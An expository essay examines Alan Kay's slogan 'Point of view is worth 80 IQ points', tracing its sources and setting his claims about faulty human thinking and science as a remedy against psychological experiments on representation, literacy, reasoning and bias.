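# Alan Kay on the limits of the human mind, science, and "point of view is worth 80 IQ points"

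## Alan Kay and the slogan of 1982

Alan Kay is an American computer scientist who helped to invent personal computing and gave object-oriented programming its name. He has long argued that human brains have built-in faults and that modern science is a set of inventions for getting around them. By modern science he means the methods that Galileo, Bacon and Newton began in the 17th century. He also argues that a good way of looking at a problem can matter more than raw intelligence, which he sums up in the slogan "Point of view is worth 80 IQ points." A point of view here means the concepts, notation and assumptions through which a person sees a problem. Kay also calls it an "outlook" or a "perspective".

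Kay studied mathematics and biology, entered graduate school at the University of Utah in 1966 and joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) at the start of the 1970s. There he designed Smalltalk, a programming language that builds everything out of "objects", small units that keep their own data and respond to messages. In *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, written in 1992, Kay gives much of the credit to Dan Ingalls, who made the language run, and to Adele Goldberg, who worked out how to teach it. Smalltalk was part of a larger project, the Dynabook, a notebook-sized wireless computer for children that Kay first modeled in cardboard, with lead pellets inside to test the weight. He later worked at Atari, Apple, Disney and Hewlett-Packard. In 2003 he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on object-oriented languages, Smalltalk and personal computing, according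 to the citation reprinted in *Alan Kay* (2009). Children's education has occupied him since the late 1960s, when he saw the mathematician Seymour Papert's colleagues teaching schoolchildren to program.

### The record of the talk

The written record of the slogan begins with notes by Andy Hertzfeld, a programmer on Apple's original Macintosh team. In July 1982 he attended Creative Think, a computer-industry seminar where Kay gave the last talk of the day. Hertzfeld recalls in *Creative Think* (2024) that he wrote down as much of the talk as he could, then transcribed his notes onto a single page and copied it for the rest of the team.

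The page, dated 20 July, is a list of maxims, including one that a computer shouldn't act as if it knows everything. "Point of view is worth 80 IQ points" appears without explanation as the fourth of seven entries under the heading "Slogans", between a jibe at systems programmers and a warning that good ideas don't often scale.

Some of these lines were already old. In his history of Smalltalk, Kay credits the warning about scaling to Bob Barton, a computer designer who taught at Utah, and traces the first maxim on the page, that the best way to predict the future is to invent it, to a quarrel with a Xerox planner in the early 1970s. The IQ line was probably also several years old when Hertzfeld recorded it. *"Point of view is worth 80 IQ points" explained* (Kerr, 2006) quotes a passage, without giving its source, in which Kay calls the line a slogan "we had" at PARC.

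Other wordings circulate. Wikiquote's page *Alan Kay* lists "A change in perspective is worth 80 IQ points" and "Perspective is worth 80 IQ points" beside the 1982 version. On the discussion page *Talk:Alan Kay*, someone signing as Alan recognizes every quotation except a remark about school, but it's unclear from the comment which wordings the page included at the time. The writer Michael Nielsen titled a 2011 post *A change of perspective is worth 80 IQ points*. He was quoting from memory, and a reader corrected him in the comments.

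"Point of view" is by far the best sourced version. Hertzfeld wrote it down at the talk, and Kay put it in print at least twice, in the Smalltalk history and in *The Power Of The Context* (2004), his remarks on receiving an engineering prize. He may well have used the other forms on stage. Lines like these are easily misquoted, and when Apple Matters retold the story in *July 20, 1982*, it reversed "Better is the enemy of best".

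### Kay's explanations

Kay's fullest account of the slogan is a story about Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Newell visited PARC in the early 1970s with a theory of how people think, and the researchers challenged him to prove it by solving a programming problem while they recorded his steps. He had to make a new list from an old one, with the items in odd positions first, then those in even positions, so that a, b, c, d, e becomes a, c, e, b, d.

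Newell thought in the style of an older programming language, in which the programmer moves pointers from one memory location to another. He struggled for more than half an hour and ended up with a bug. Kay thought in the style of LISP, a language that builds programs out of functions, and wrote down almost at once that the answer is odds(x) followed by evens(x). A few seconds later he had defined both. The odds of a list are its first item followed by the odds of the list without its first two items. The evens are the odds of the list without its first item. In this notation, a careful statement of the problem is already the program. Kay considered Newell "much smarter than I" and concluded, "I wasn't smarter but I had a much better internal thinking tool".

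The story is weak evidence. Kay tells it twenty years later, the problem suits LISP unusually well, and Newell was working in front of an audience. But it does make clear what Kay means. The two men's ability does not change, and the notation accounts for the difference.

In 2004 Kay broadened the slogan's meaning. He said he had loved ideas all his life, but nothing very interesting came of it until he reached Utah and the research community funded by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He compared this to a fish, which still waves its fins on land but gets different results in water. Kay equates this "power of the context" with the slogan and names science and engineering as its famous examples. On this reading, the 80 points cover colleagues, money and shared ambition as well as concepts and notation, which makes the claim harder to test. Kay also says in the same remarks that ARPA and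 PARC picked people for ability and drive, so we can't tell from their record how much a point of view was worth apart from talent.

In some later talks, Kay contrasted IQ with knowledge and outlook. In the lecture "Normal Considered Harmful", which *How Complex is "Personal Computing"?* (2009) places at the University of Illinois in October 2009, he said that knowledge almost always trumps IQ. In "Programming and Scaling", a talk in Potsdam that *Alan Kay on Simplicity* (2024) dates to 21 July 2011, he gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who could imagine vehicles but had no engine to drive them. Henry Ford was nowhere near Leonardo in genius, but he could build working cars because he lived in a century that had engines.

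The comparison shows the value of knowledge better than the value of outlook. Ford had fuel, machine tools and other people's engines, and it would be odd to call all of that a way of seeing. Calculus is a clearer example. Newton and Leibniz invented it, and students who could never have done so now use it to solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians of the 16th century.

### The number, and a multiplication

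The 80 points are a way of saying "a great deal", and nobody measured them. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15, which makes 80 points about 5.3 standard deviations. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in 20 million would score at least 80 points above the average. The widely used Wechsler tests stop at 160, so they could not measure a gain of that size in an average person.

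In the passage Kerr quotes, Kay uses arithmetic as an example. He says that in Roman times only geniuses could multiply two numbers together, and adds, "We haven't gotten any smarter, we've just changed our representation system." In Roman numerals, 47 × 23 is XLVII × XXIII.

One way to do it on paper is to write 47 out in full as XXXXVII and deal with XXIII symbol by symbol. Multiplying by X turns every X into C, every V into L and every I into X, which gives CCCCLXX. XXIII has two X's, so that result goes down twice. It also has three I's, so XXXXVII itself goes down three times. The result is a heap of symbols:

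| Symbol | From the two X's | From the three I's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (100) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| L (50) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X (10) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| V (5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| I (1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The next step is to trade groups of numerals for larger ones. Five of the I's make a V, leaving one I and four V's. The four V's make two X's, bringing the X's to eighteen. Fifteen of those make three L's, leaving three X's and five L's. Four of the L's make two C's, bringing the C's to ten, and those make an M. The result is MLXXXI, or 1,081.

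In positional numerals, where a digit's place fixes its value, 47 × 23 splits into 47 × 3, which is 141, and 47 × 20, which is 940, and the two add up to 1,081. A ten-year-old can do this with four products from the multiplication table, some carrying and one addition.

Kay's "only geniuses" is too strong, though. The Roman method is tedious, but it requires only counting and patience. A commenter on Kerr's post also objects that the Romans calculated on the abacus and used numerals only to write down the results. The historical objection is fair, since trading five of one symbol for one of the next is much like what a person does with the beads. It weakens the general point less, because an abacus is itself an inherited representation that spares its user some thinking. Positional notation also requires training, since it works for people who have spent a good part of their childhood learning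 the tables.

### Experiments on representation

Psychologists have tested the general idea in controlled experiments. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Newell's longtime collaborator Herbert Simon started with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. They recast the three-disk puzzle as stories about three monsters holding three crystal globes. In some versions the monsters pass the globes to one another, and in others each monster keeps its globe and makes it shrink or swell.

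Every position and legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others, so a solution to one is a solution to all. Yet people took, on average, about 16 times as long to solve the hardest versions as the easiest. Changing the size of globes took roughly twice as long as moving them.

The researchers traced much of the difficulty to the rules. "Never put a larger disk on a smaller one" is easy to picture, and even easier with real disks. In another version, if two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change. Keeping that rule in mind takes up memory that the solver needs for planning. Once people knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they usually finished quickly.

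Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), changed the numbers in a problem and left the story alone. They gave 60 students 15 problems about judging a probability from new evidence. In the best known, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer get a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of those without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have the disease? The solver has to work out

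(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

The other version describes the same situation in counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive; of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. The answer is 8 out of 8 + 95, again about 7.8%. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and in 46% with counts. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used a shorter layout that left less to calculate, these rates were 28% and 50%.

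Later work found the same effect but lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 226 performance estimates from 35 articles in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (2017). On average, about 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and about 24% with counts, so about three in four still got the wrong answer with counts. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think human minds handle counts more naturally, while others think counts simply make it clear which group is part of which.

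Both bodies of work test the effect of representation, but not Kay's figure of 80 IQ points. There is no sound way to convert a 16-fold difference in time, or a rise from 4% to 24%, into IQ points. The researchers also gave people a ready-made representation, and finding a better one unaided is a different and probably harder task.

### A number without a sign

Jim McGee, a consultant who describes working with Kay in *Point of view is worth 80 IQ points* (2019), notes in *Alan Kay and Six Sigma* that Kay never specifies whether the points are added or subtracted. McGee writes that a wrong frame of reference is just as likely to subtract 80 points as a right one is to add them. The equal likelihood is a guess, but the logic is sound because every case so far compares one point of view with another. The Newell story, for example, could also be told as one about a brilliant man whose habits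 of notation delayed him by half an hour.

Kay had seen this himself. In his history of Smalltalk, he warns that inadequate tools reshape their users' thinking as surely as good ones do, and he applies the warning to his own language. He writes that LISP and Smalltalk are so compelling that "they eat their young", meaning that what people build in them resembles the language instead of a new idea. By 1976 he wanted to scrap Smalltalk and start again.

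Nielsen instead takes Kay's slogan to mean that intellectual capacities "aren't innate" and can change dramatically with perspective, although people talk of cleverness as a fixed part of someone's makeup. He planned to demonstrate this by offering a dollar to whichever of two listeners first stood up on hearing the word "points", thinking they would then follow the talk more closely. An online commenter replied that they might listen for that one word and miss everything else, and Nielsen agreed that this was a good point. He never tried it, because the organizers asked him for an impromptu talk instead.

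Kay's own explanations don't go that far. When he says "I wasn't smarter" and "we haven't gotten any smarter," he is attributing the gain to the tool and treating mental capacity as unchanged. The experiments fit his version better, since they show that people do better on a task after someone restates it, but don't show whether those people do better at anything else.

Kay's teaching gives a further reason for caution. In the spring of 1974 he taught Smalltalk to 20 adults at PARC who were not programmers. They got through the early material faster than the children had, but got stuck on a small program, proposed by one of them, that would work like a card file. Kay wrote it that night and showed them how the next day, but none of them could do it alone. He counted 17 ideas in the program that were not obvious. The adults had the notation but lacked the stock of ideas that a programmer brings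 to it, and Kay came to think that most people need years to build one up. After thirty years among programmers, he also saw "no discernible influence of programming on their general ability to think well".

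## Science as a remedy for faults in human thinking, 1997 to 2009

Kay's disappointment with programming fits a view he has held for decades, that people rarely think well unless they have learned methods for catching their own mistakes. He argues that people mistake their beliefs for reality and prefer stories to systems, so they overlook contradictions in what they believe. Good intentions do little to correct this, because people have to use their faulty minds to look for the faults. Methods invented to find and correct errors partly help, and he considers modern science the strongest of them.

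### Stories and systems

Kay's fullest account of the trouble with stories is *Powerful Ideas Need Love Too!*, his written remarks to Congress in 1995. He had seen a film in which Harvard seniors and professors explained the seasons and the phases of the Moon. He reported that about 95% got them wrong. Most said that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and that Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. The seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis, and the phases depend on how much of the Moon's sunlit half faces us.

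He later asked students and professors at UCLA the same questions and got similar answers. He then asked them what season it is in Australia when North America has summer. They all knew it was winter, which couldn't be true if summer came from the whole Earth being nearer the Sun. He also asked whether they had ever seen the Sun and the Moon in the sky together. They all had, yet Earth's shadow points directly away from the Sun, so it can't fall on the Moon when both are in the sky. Only a few people began to see the problem, and they did so slowly.

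Kay was less bothered by their mistakes about astronomy than by their failure to notice that facts they already knew refuted their theories. He calls this story thinking, which means explaining the world through narratives and proverbs that feel right without checking whether they fit together. For example, people say "absence makes the heart grow fonder" when their family is glad to see them after a trip and "out of sight, out of mind" when it isn't, without minding that the two proverbs conflict.

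The evidence is weaker than "95%" suggests. The film was probably *A Private Universe* (1987), for which only 23 people were questioned, and Kay's own survey was a conversation after a talk. People asked a surprise question may also search their memories less carefully than they would with time and a pencil. Still, the episode shows that educated people can hold a theory alongside a fact that refutes it. Kay claims this habit is part of our "basic 'wiring'", but the episode doesn't show that. He also blames schools that teach science as separate facts, and such teaching could produce the same result.

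Kay wanted children to become fluent in stories as well as in logical argument and "systems dynamics", the study of how the parts of a changing system affect one another. He pointed out that a theater and a political rally both offer a stage, fine words and stirring music, but that an audience should let itself be carried away at the theater and stay on guard at the rally.

### Kay's definition of science

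Kay's description of science goes back at least to *Etoys and SimStories*, a 1997 text about software for children that his group wrote at Disney. The programmer Patrick Dubroy (2024), who posted the 1997 passage online, had heard the description from Kay many times, in many forms. In August 2009, in a mailing-list discussion called *Physics*, Kay described science as the process of bringing "what's out there" and what we can represent in symbols into as close a relation as possible.

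In *The Center of "Why?"*, a 2004 lecture in Kyoto, Kay explained the idea with two maps, one of India drawn by English surveyors in the 19th century and one of Tolkien's Middle-earth. Both are detailed and convincing, and nobody could tell from the paper alone which place exists. Mathematics has the same limitation. In *Background on How Children Learn* (2003), Kay notes that we can describe a gravity that weakens with the cube of distance, but careful measurement finds only one that weakens with the square. Even a good map is approximate. Newton's theory gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and Kay says that Einstein's, which gets it right, is incomplete too.

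In these later texts, Kay weakened the contrast between science and stories. In 1995 he said that the great scientific and political ideas of the last 400 years were not in story form. In 2004 he called scientific representations "still story-like", and in 2009 he counted even mathematics as a story. The later version is better, because a consistent system can be just as false as a proverb. Middle-earth's geography, for example, is orderly but fictional. Beliefs have to fit together, but people also have to check them against the world.

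### The tabletops and the falling objects

Kay made this argument to a general audience in a 2007 TED talk, *A powerful idea about ideas*. He showed a drawing of two tables, one that looked long and narrow and another that looked much squarer. When he rotated one tabletop and laid it over the other, they matched exactly. He said he had seen this hundreds of times and still couldn't see the two as equal. Knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it, which makes it his best evidence that good intentions are not enough. Artists get around it by measuring with a stiff arm and a straight edge.

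Kay concludes from the table illusion that "the world is not as it seems" and that what we call reality is a "waking dream". A drawing is weak support for such broad claims. The illusion arises because the brain reads flat shapes as solid tables seen at an angle, which is usually correct. Beliefs are also easier to change than visual perception. At UCLA, Kay found that a few people began to doubt their theories after he reminded them of what they already knew.

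Kay called the remedies "brainlets", little additional parts for the brain that people have invented over the last 400 years. They include telescopes and microscopes, ways of reasoning and, most importantly for him, the ability to change perspective. He then showed children acquiring one in Gillian Ishijima's class, where six-year-olds used tiles to build larger and larger copies of a shape. A girl called Lauren noticed that the first took one tile, the second three more, making four, and the third five more, making nine. When the children put all their work on the floor, they found that every shape grew by the same numbers.

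Older children met the pattern again when they programmed a toy car. Suppose the car starts at position 0 with a speed of 1, and at each tick of the clock the program moves it forward by its speed and then raises the speed by 2:

| Tick | Position | Distance since the last tick | Increase in that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

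The positions are the square numbers, and the distances between them are the odd numbers, which rise by a constant 2. That constant is the acceleration, which a child can find by subtracting twice, without algebra.

Four months later the children timed falling objects, but stopwatches were too crude for a drop that lasted about a second. One child chose a shot put and a sponge ball because their weights were so different, and proposed dropping them at the same time. To the class's amazement, they fell together. Next the children filmed a drop, took frames about a fifth of a second apart and measured how far the ball had moved between them. Each distance was longer than the last by the same amount, as with the car. The ball falls about 20 centimeters in the first fifth of a second, so after four intervals it has fallen 16 times as far, or a little over 3 meters. In a 2003 mailing-list post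 about an earlier class, Kay describes the last step, in which the children wrote a program that made a painted object fall in time with the film.

Kay was wrong to tell his audience that no adult had tried the experiment before Galileo. John Philoponus reported in the sixth century that a heavy weight and a much lighter one land at almost the same time, and Simon Stevin published a similar test in 1586. This error only partly weakens Kay's argument, because many scholars kept teaching Aristotle's view for a thousand years after Philoponus contradicted it.

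*Teaching and Learning*, from Kay's Viewpoints Research Institute, reports that more than 90% of fifth graders succeed in such projects, and that 70% of American college students fail to understand the same model of gravity. The two figures aren't comparable, because the institute doesn't describe its test or say how many children took part. Adults also gave the children a great deal of help by choosing the camera, the frames and the earlier exercise with the car. Kay considers this kind of help essential, since the original discoveries took hundreds of years. The lesson is good evidence that ten-year-olds can use a scientific method, but it provides little evidence about whether they could invent one.

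### Literacy and the Vai

The National Academy of Engineering printed *Statement by Alan Kay* (2008) with its summary of a workshop on technology and peacebuilding. In the statement, Kay called science humanity's strongest attempt to get around "the 'poor thinking' built into our brains". He thought politics needed such error-correcting processes even more than physics and biology do. But he said that most adults who did not grow up with the idea that the world is not as it seems, including most teachers, find it difficult.

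Kay treats reading and writing as an older remedy of the same kind. He writes that anthropologists found "qualitatively different thought patterns" in literate cultures than in oral ones, and could explain this only by the skills of reading and writing. He takes the idea that a medium changes its users whatever its content from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In his 2003 note, Kay suggests that writing may have this effect because it lets people discuss things at a length and depth that speech rarely allows. Print supports still more complex arguments, because every copy matches the corrected proof. He fears that television and mobile phones could undo the gain by bringing back oral habits of thought, and he wonders whether the benefit comes from the difficulty of learning to read.

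This claim is hard to establish because people who can read have usually been to school. When the psychologist Alexander Luria tested villagers in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s, those with some schooling were more willing to reason from premises outside their own experience. But they had also joined collective farms and taken up new kinds of work, so literacy was only one of several possible causes.

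Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai people of Liberia have their own script, which Vai men invented in the 19th century. People learn it from friends and relatives, not at school, and use it mainly for letters and records. Other Vai read Arabic, which they learn by studying the Qur'an, or English, which they learn at school, and many cannot read. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared these groups on tests of sorting, memory and logic.

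Readers of the Vai script showed no general advantage over people who could not read. Schooling made more difference, especially when people had to explain their answers. Literacy brought some narrower benefits that matched how people used it. Vai readers, who wrote letters to people elsewhere, were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it. Those who had memorized the Qur'an were better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

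The Vai study is strong evidence against the simple version of Kay's claim, that learning to read and write is enough to change how people think in general. He could reply that he meant fluent reading of long arguments, which letters and accounts don't require. That is reasonable, but it attributes the change to how people use writing and who teaches them, rather than to writing itself. The study also leaves open whether print changed whole societies over centuries, since it compared people in one society at one time.

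### Bacon's idols

Kay explained what set modern science apart in an email of 30 June 2009, *Comments on David Kokorowski, David Pritchard and "Mastering" Educational SW*. A correspondent, K. K. Subramaniam, had asked whether the desire for deeper principles isn't part of the human mind anyway. Kay agreed that people everywhere have this desire, but said they differ in which explanations satisfy them. He recalled a fruitless argument with lunch companions in Europe over whether Aristotle was a scientist. They were using "science" in its old sense of gathering knowledge, and he should have said "modern science". He credited Galileo and a few others with starting modern science, Newton with first showing its power, and Francis Bacon with describing it as a "debugging process" for what is wrong with our minds.

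Debugging is a programmer's word for finding and removing errors. Bacon, an English philosopher and statesman, wrote of "idols", false gods that keep the mind from seeing nature as it is. He described four kinds in *Novum Organum* (1620), and Robert Crease's *The new idols* (2013) summarizes them for modern readers.

Idols of the tribe are weaknesses of the human mind, such as seeing patterns where there are none. Bacon tells of a skeptic at a temple that displayed pictures of people who had made vows and survived shipwreck. The skeptic asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. Idols of the cave come from a person's own temperament and training. Bacon's example is William Gilbert, who studied magnets and then built a whole philosophy on them. Idols of the marketplace come from language, as when people argue about "fortune" as if the word had to name something real.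 Idols of the theater are systems of thought whose inner logic captivates their followers, and Bacon put Plato's philosophy among them.

The list suits Kay's purpose, but only the idols of the tribe are clearly faults that everyone is born with. The others come in large part from upbringing, language and teaching, so Bacon gives less support than Kay implies to the idea that poor thinking is "built into our brains". Bacon is also an incomplete guide to modern science. Crease points out that Bacon had no appreciation of mathematics and wrote as though discovery only required setting up the right conditions for observing nature. Galileo and Newton brought in the mathematics that the falling-object lesson depends on.

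Kay also points out that humans had been around for at least 40,000 years before modern science arose in the 17th century. He takes the long delay as a sign of how easily appearances, beliefs and customs fool us. But the delay may have other causes. For most of that time people had no writing, let alone printing, and Kay considers the printing press critical to the rise of modern science.

Subramaniam objected that great shifts in thought had happened before, especially in South and East Asia, and that Galileo and Newton belonged to a long line. Kay replied the same day that he cared less about who had shifted people's thinking than about which ways of thinking produce strong models. Someone with pneumonia has many traditions to choose from, he wrote, and most people will choose the one that led to the discovery of bacteria and antibiotics. The example is a good argument for the power of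 modern science but a weaker one for a sudden break in the 17th century, because effective drugs for bacterial pneumonia arrived only in the 1930s and 1940s.

### Reasoning in groups

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber dispute the idea that human reasoning is faulty by nature. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that it evolved to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. On their theory, someone who looks only for reasons on their own side is acting like a lawyer and can leave the opposing case to the opponent. Reasoning should therefore go wrong when people think alone and improve when they argue with people who disagree.

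One of their main examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Many people choose E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a problem of this type in 1998, 9% solved it alone, but 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups succeeded only when at least one member could have solved it alone, their success rate would be about 38% to 43%. Discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

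Kay's view is consistent with much of this. In a 1999 interview, EDUCAUSE's *Software Design, the Future of Programming and the Art of Learning*, he says that science works because it is public and open to other people's criticism. His 2003 note lists helpful criticism among the skills all scientists learn. He also says in the Kyoto lecture that evolution shaped living things to survive, "not necessarily to get a clear picture of the universe". A mind could therefore be well adapted to winning arguments but poorly suited to physics. Kay would have to give up the idea that poor thinking is simply a defect in each brain, since the same people can think much better together.

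Discussion can't replace measurement, however. A roomful of people looking at Kay's two tables will agree that they are different, and will discover their mistake only by using a ruler or a cutout. Mercier and Sperber themselves note that people who already agree tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other.

Their theory has more serious consequences for Kay's ideas about education, which concentrate on what each child learns to do. If they are right, schools should also give children plenty of practice disagreeing with one another. The falling-object lesson hints at this. Kay says that only about one child in a class of 30 goes straight to the point, like the one with the shot put and the sponge ball. But once that child had the idea, the whole class could see the result.

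## Human power and human wisdom, 2010 to 2025

In later interviews and essays, Kay extended his argument from science to civilization. Devon Zuegel interviewed him for *Alan Kay on the context and catalysts of personal computing*, a podcast that the software company Notion released on 16 September 2021. He described civilization there as a set of processes for countering "the things that are wrong with our brain". He had long described science as a way of correcting errors, and he now put democracy beside it, naming equal rights as one of democracy's hardest ideas to teach. People can't change the brain itself, he said, but training can change some of its processes.

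Taken literally, this is wrong, because learning physically changes the connections between brain cells. Kay seems to mean that every child is born with the same tendencies, so each generation has to be taught again. Progress then has to come from culture, because laws, books and methods outlast the people who invent them.

Kay again uses contradictory proverbs as his example of uncorrected thinking. He told Zuegel a legend about Solon, the Athenian lawmaker of the sixth century BC, who had the citizens write their principles on the walls of their buildings. When they walked around town and compared the principles, they noticed that they contradicted each other. In the story, writing helps people by letting them see side by side beliefs they had only remembered separately, not by making them cleverer.

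Conflicting proverbs aren't always a sign of poor thinking, though. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice on different occasions, and it takes judgement to know which one to follow. Kay's complaint applies to people who choose a proverb because it feels right and then treat it as a reason.

### Scaling

Kay told Zuegel that scaling is one of the simplest things schools fail to teach. By this he means how a thing's effects change when its size, speed or power grows many times over. Even a tenfold increase can produce a different kind of effect. If someone shows you two pictures a second, you see separate pictures, but at twenty a second they fuse into a film.

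He gives a clearer example in *How?*, a draft paper for a summit of the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, an environmental charity, on 13 June 2019. Almost anyone can build a doghouse, he writes, but almost no one can build one 100 times larger. The weight of a structure grows with its volume, while its strength grows roughly with the cross-section of its parts:

| Times longer, wider and higher | Strength | Weight | Weight per unit of strength |
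|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The giant doghouse is therefore 100 times weaker relative to its weight. The New Orleans Superdome is about 200 times the size of a doghouse, and its builders had to use quite different methods.

These examples show that scaling has surprising effects, but not that our brains "can hardly handle it", as Kay says. Psychologists' experiments since the 1970s support his claim better. People shown the start of a series that grows by a constant percentage usually underestimate, often badly, how large it will become.

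In the same paper, Kay traces many of the world's largest problems to a genetic heritage of "coping at small scales". He cites six common biases from the book *The Ostrich Paradox*, including short-sightedness, optimism and following the herd, and argues that all of them helped people survive for most of human history. Copying the neighbors, for instance, is sensible when nobody knows much, but it works badly for judging the climate, where specialists know far more than everyone else.

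One of Kay's examples is the dead zone in the Gulf of Mexico. Fertilizer runs off millions of farms into rivers and feeds algae in the Gulf, which leave the water with too little oxygen for most animals to survive. Kay blames a lack of imagination among farmers and local governments, and adds that each state controls only its own stretch of river. This divided control may matter more. A farmer who understands the whole process still gains from using fertilizer and bears almost none of the harm, so better education alone might change little. Rules or payments that cover the whole river would give the farmer a reason to use less.

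### Powers multiplied by billions

Kay worries most about scaling when it applies to power. He told Zuegel that giving a cave person a spear a million times as powerful as an ordinary one, without any training, is "much worse than a million bad cave people with spears". He doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a million people disagree and get in one another's way, whereas nobody can restrain the person with the powerful spear. In the same interview he recalls a scheme, evidently Plato's, in which people become guardians of the state at about 55, once they are supposed to be wise enough. He says the difficulty is making sure that "the wisdom exceeds the power".

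He returned to the subject on 18 July 2025 in a letter to young creators for the Steve Jobs Archive. He writes that human cleverness has increased our physical and mental powers "by factors of billions", but that we still handle waste, power and slow changes with our "cave ancestor's brain". Tomahawk missiles have replaced the spear, the whole planet has become the garbage dump, and lies that once fooled a village now travel over a worldwide network.

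"Billions" is a loose figure. A thrown spear carries about 150 joules of energy. A warhead equal to 300 kilograms of TNT releases about 1.3 billion joules, roughly 8 million times as much as the spear, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb releases nearly 30 trillion times as much as the spear. There is no such unit for mental powers or for wisdom, which for Kay is the judgement needed to decide whether and how to use a power, so nobody can measure the gap between them.

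Human judgement has sometimes kept up with human power. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although the damage was slow, global and invisible to the naked eye. People managed this with the same inherited brains because scientists had measured the loss and a treaty could bind many countries at once. The case fits Kay's description of civilization as a set of corrective processes, and it shows that those brains don't make failure inevitable.

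Kay concludes in the letter that creators have a duty to help society understand the implications of what they make. He says he should have spent at least ten times as much effort on helping schools and companies understand. He wants people to ask "Should we?" and "How should we?" as well as "Can we?", but he isn't asking creators to stop, because he thinks a society can also become too cautious to be adventurous. Creators often can't foresee how others will use their inventions, and they may profit from playing down the dangers, so Kay's advice also depends on citizens who can judge the issues for themselves. He says a democracy has a duty to educate them.

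### Children, museums and simulations

Kay thinks children are easiest to reach before they are "completely fastened on the common sense world", which he says happens at around seven, so he did most of his educational work in elementary schools. The limit seems less strict in his own lessons, where the children who filmed the falling ball were about ten.

Kay admires the Exploratorium, the museum that the physicist Frank Oppenheimer opened in San Francisco in 1969, as a place for a first lesson. Kay, a friend of Oppenheimer's, told Zuegel that the early exhibits were meant only to teach that the world is not as it seems. As many as 2,000 children at a time could run around 500 hands-on exhibits, and the hope was that each child would find one they would never forget. Because visitors get only about two minutes at an exhibit, Kay regards any museum as a commercial for something they must learn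 elsewhere.

*How?* includes a demonstration of this kind with two identical coins. When one coin is held twice as far from the eye as the other, its image on the retina is half as wide, yet it looks about 80% as wide. Kay presents this as belief overriding the evidence of the senses. The demonstration does show that the brain alters what the eye receives, but it is an odd example of a fault, because the coins are the same size and the alteration brings us closer to the truth.

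Computer simulations could take children further, but Kay objects to those that hide how they work. When Maxis finished SimCity, a game in which players run a city, he visited the company and complained that the game was "anti-educational" because children couldn't see the rules, change them or add their own. *Designing for Children* (2007) quotes a similar objection, that the game leads players to discover that more police stations are the answer to rising crime.

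Suppose the hidden rule is that each new police station cuts crime by a tenth. A player can work this out by trial and error and come to believe it about real cities. A child who could see and change the rule might ask where the tenth came from, make crime depend on unemployment as well, and find that a different policy now works best. Kay would rather have children build games that require them to understand something fundamental. A visible rule can still be as false as a hidden one, so the children would need to compare it with real cities, as they compared their program with the film of the ball.

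### Groups that think better than their members

The last remedy comes from Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and wanted to raise what he called the "collective IQ" of groups. Kay told Zuegel that the aim was to make a group smarter than any of its members, whereas many groups are stupider than their stupidest member.

Kay gave an example from PARC. When an argument was turning personal, the manager Bob Taylor would call for a "type two argument", in which each person had to state the other's case to the other's satisfaction. Everybody groaned because it took forever, but Kay says it took the drama out of the dispute. The rule is a practical answer to the habit, described by Mercier and Sperber, of looking only for reasons that support one's own side.

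In *How?*, Kay draws lessons from seven large projects, including wartime radar, code-breaking at Bletchley Park, ARPA's computing research and PARC. He recommends choosing exceptional people, giving them a broad vision instead of fixed goals, letting them find their own problems and teaching them to argue "to make progress, not to win". He also changes his slogan to "Context is worth 80 IQ points!" Because he chose only successful projects, the paper can't show whether failed ones had worked the same way.

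The list also includes the Manhattan Project, which employed about 600,000 people and built the first atomic bombs. It is strong evidence that a well-organized group can do what no member could do alone. It is also the clearest case of people greatly increasing their power before they had worked out how to live with it, and it shows that a group can be far cleverer than its members without being wiser.

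### Training against bias

All of these remedies depend on training whose effects last and carry over to new problems. Psychologists have tested this in adults, using games and videos about cognitive biases, which are errors that most people make in the same direction. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. In the first, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of bias, then either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. They took similar tests immediately afterwards and, if they returned, eight weeks later.

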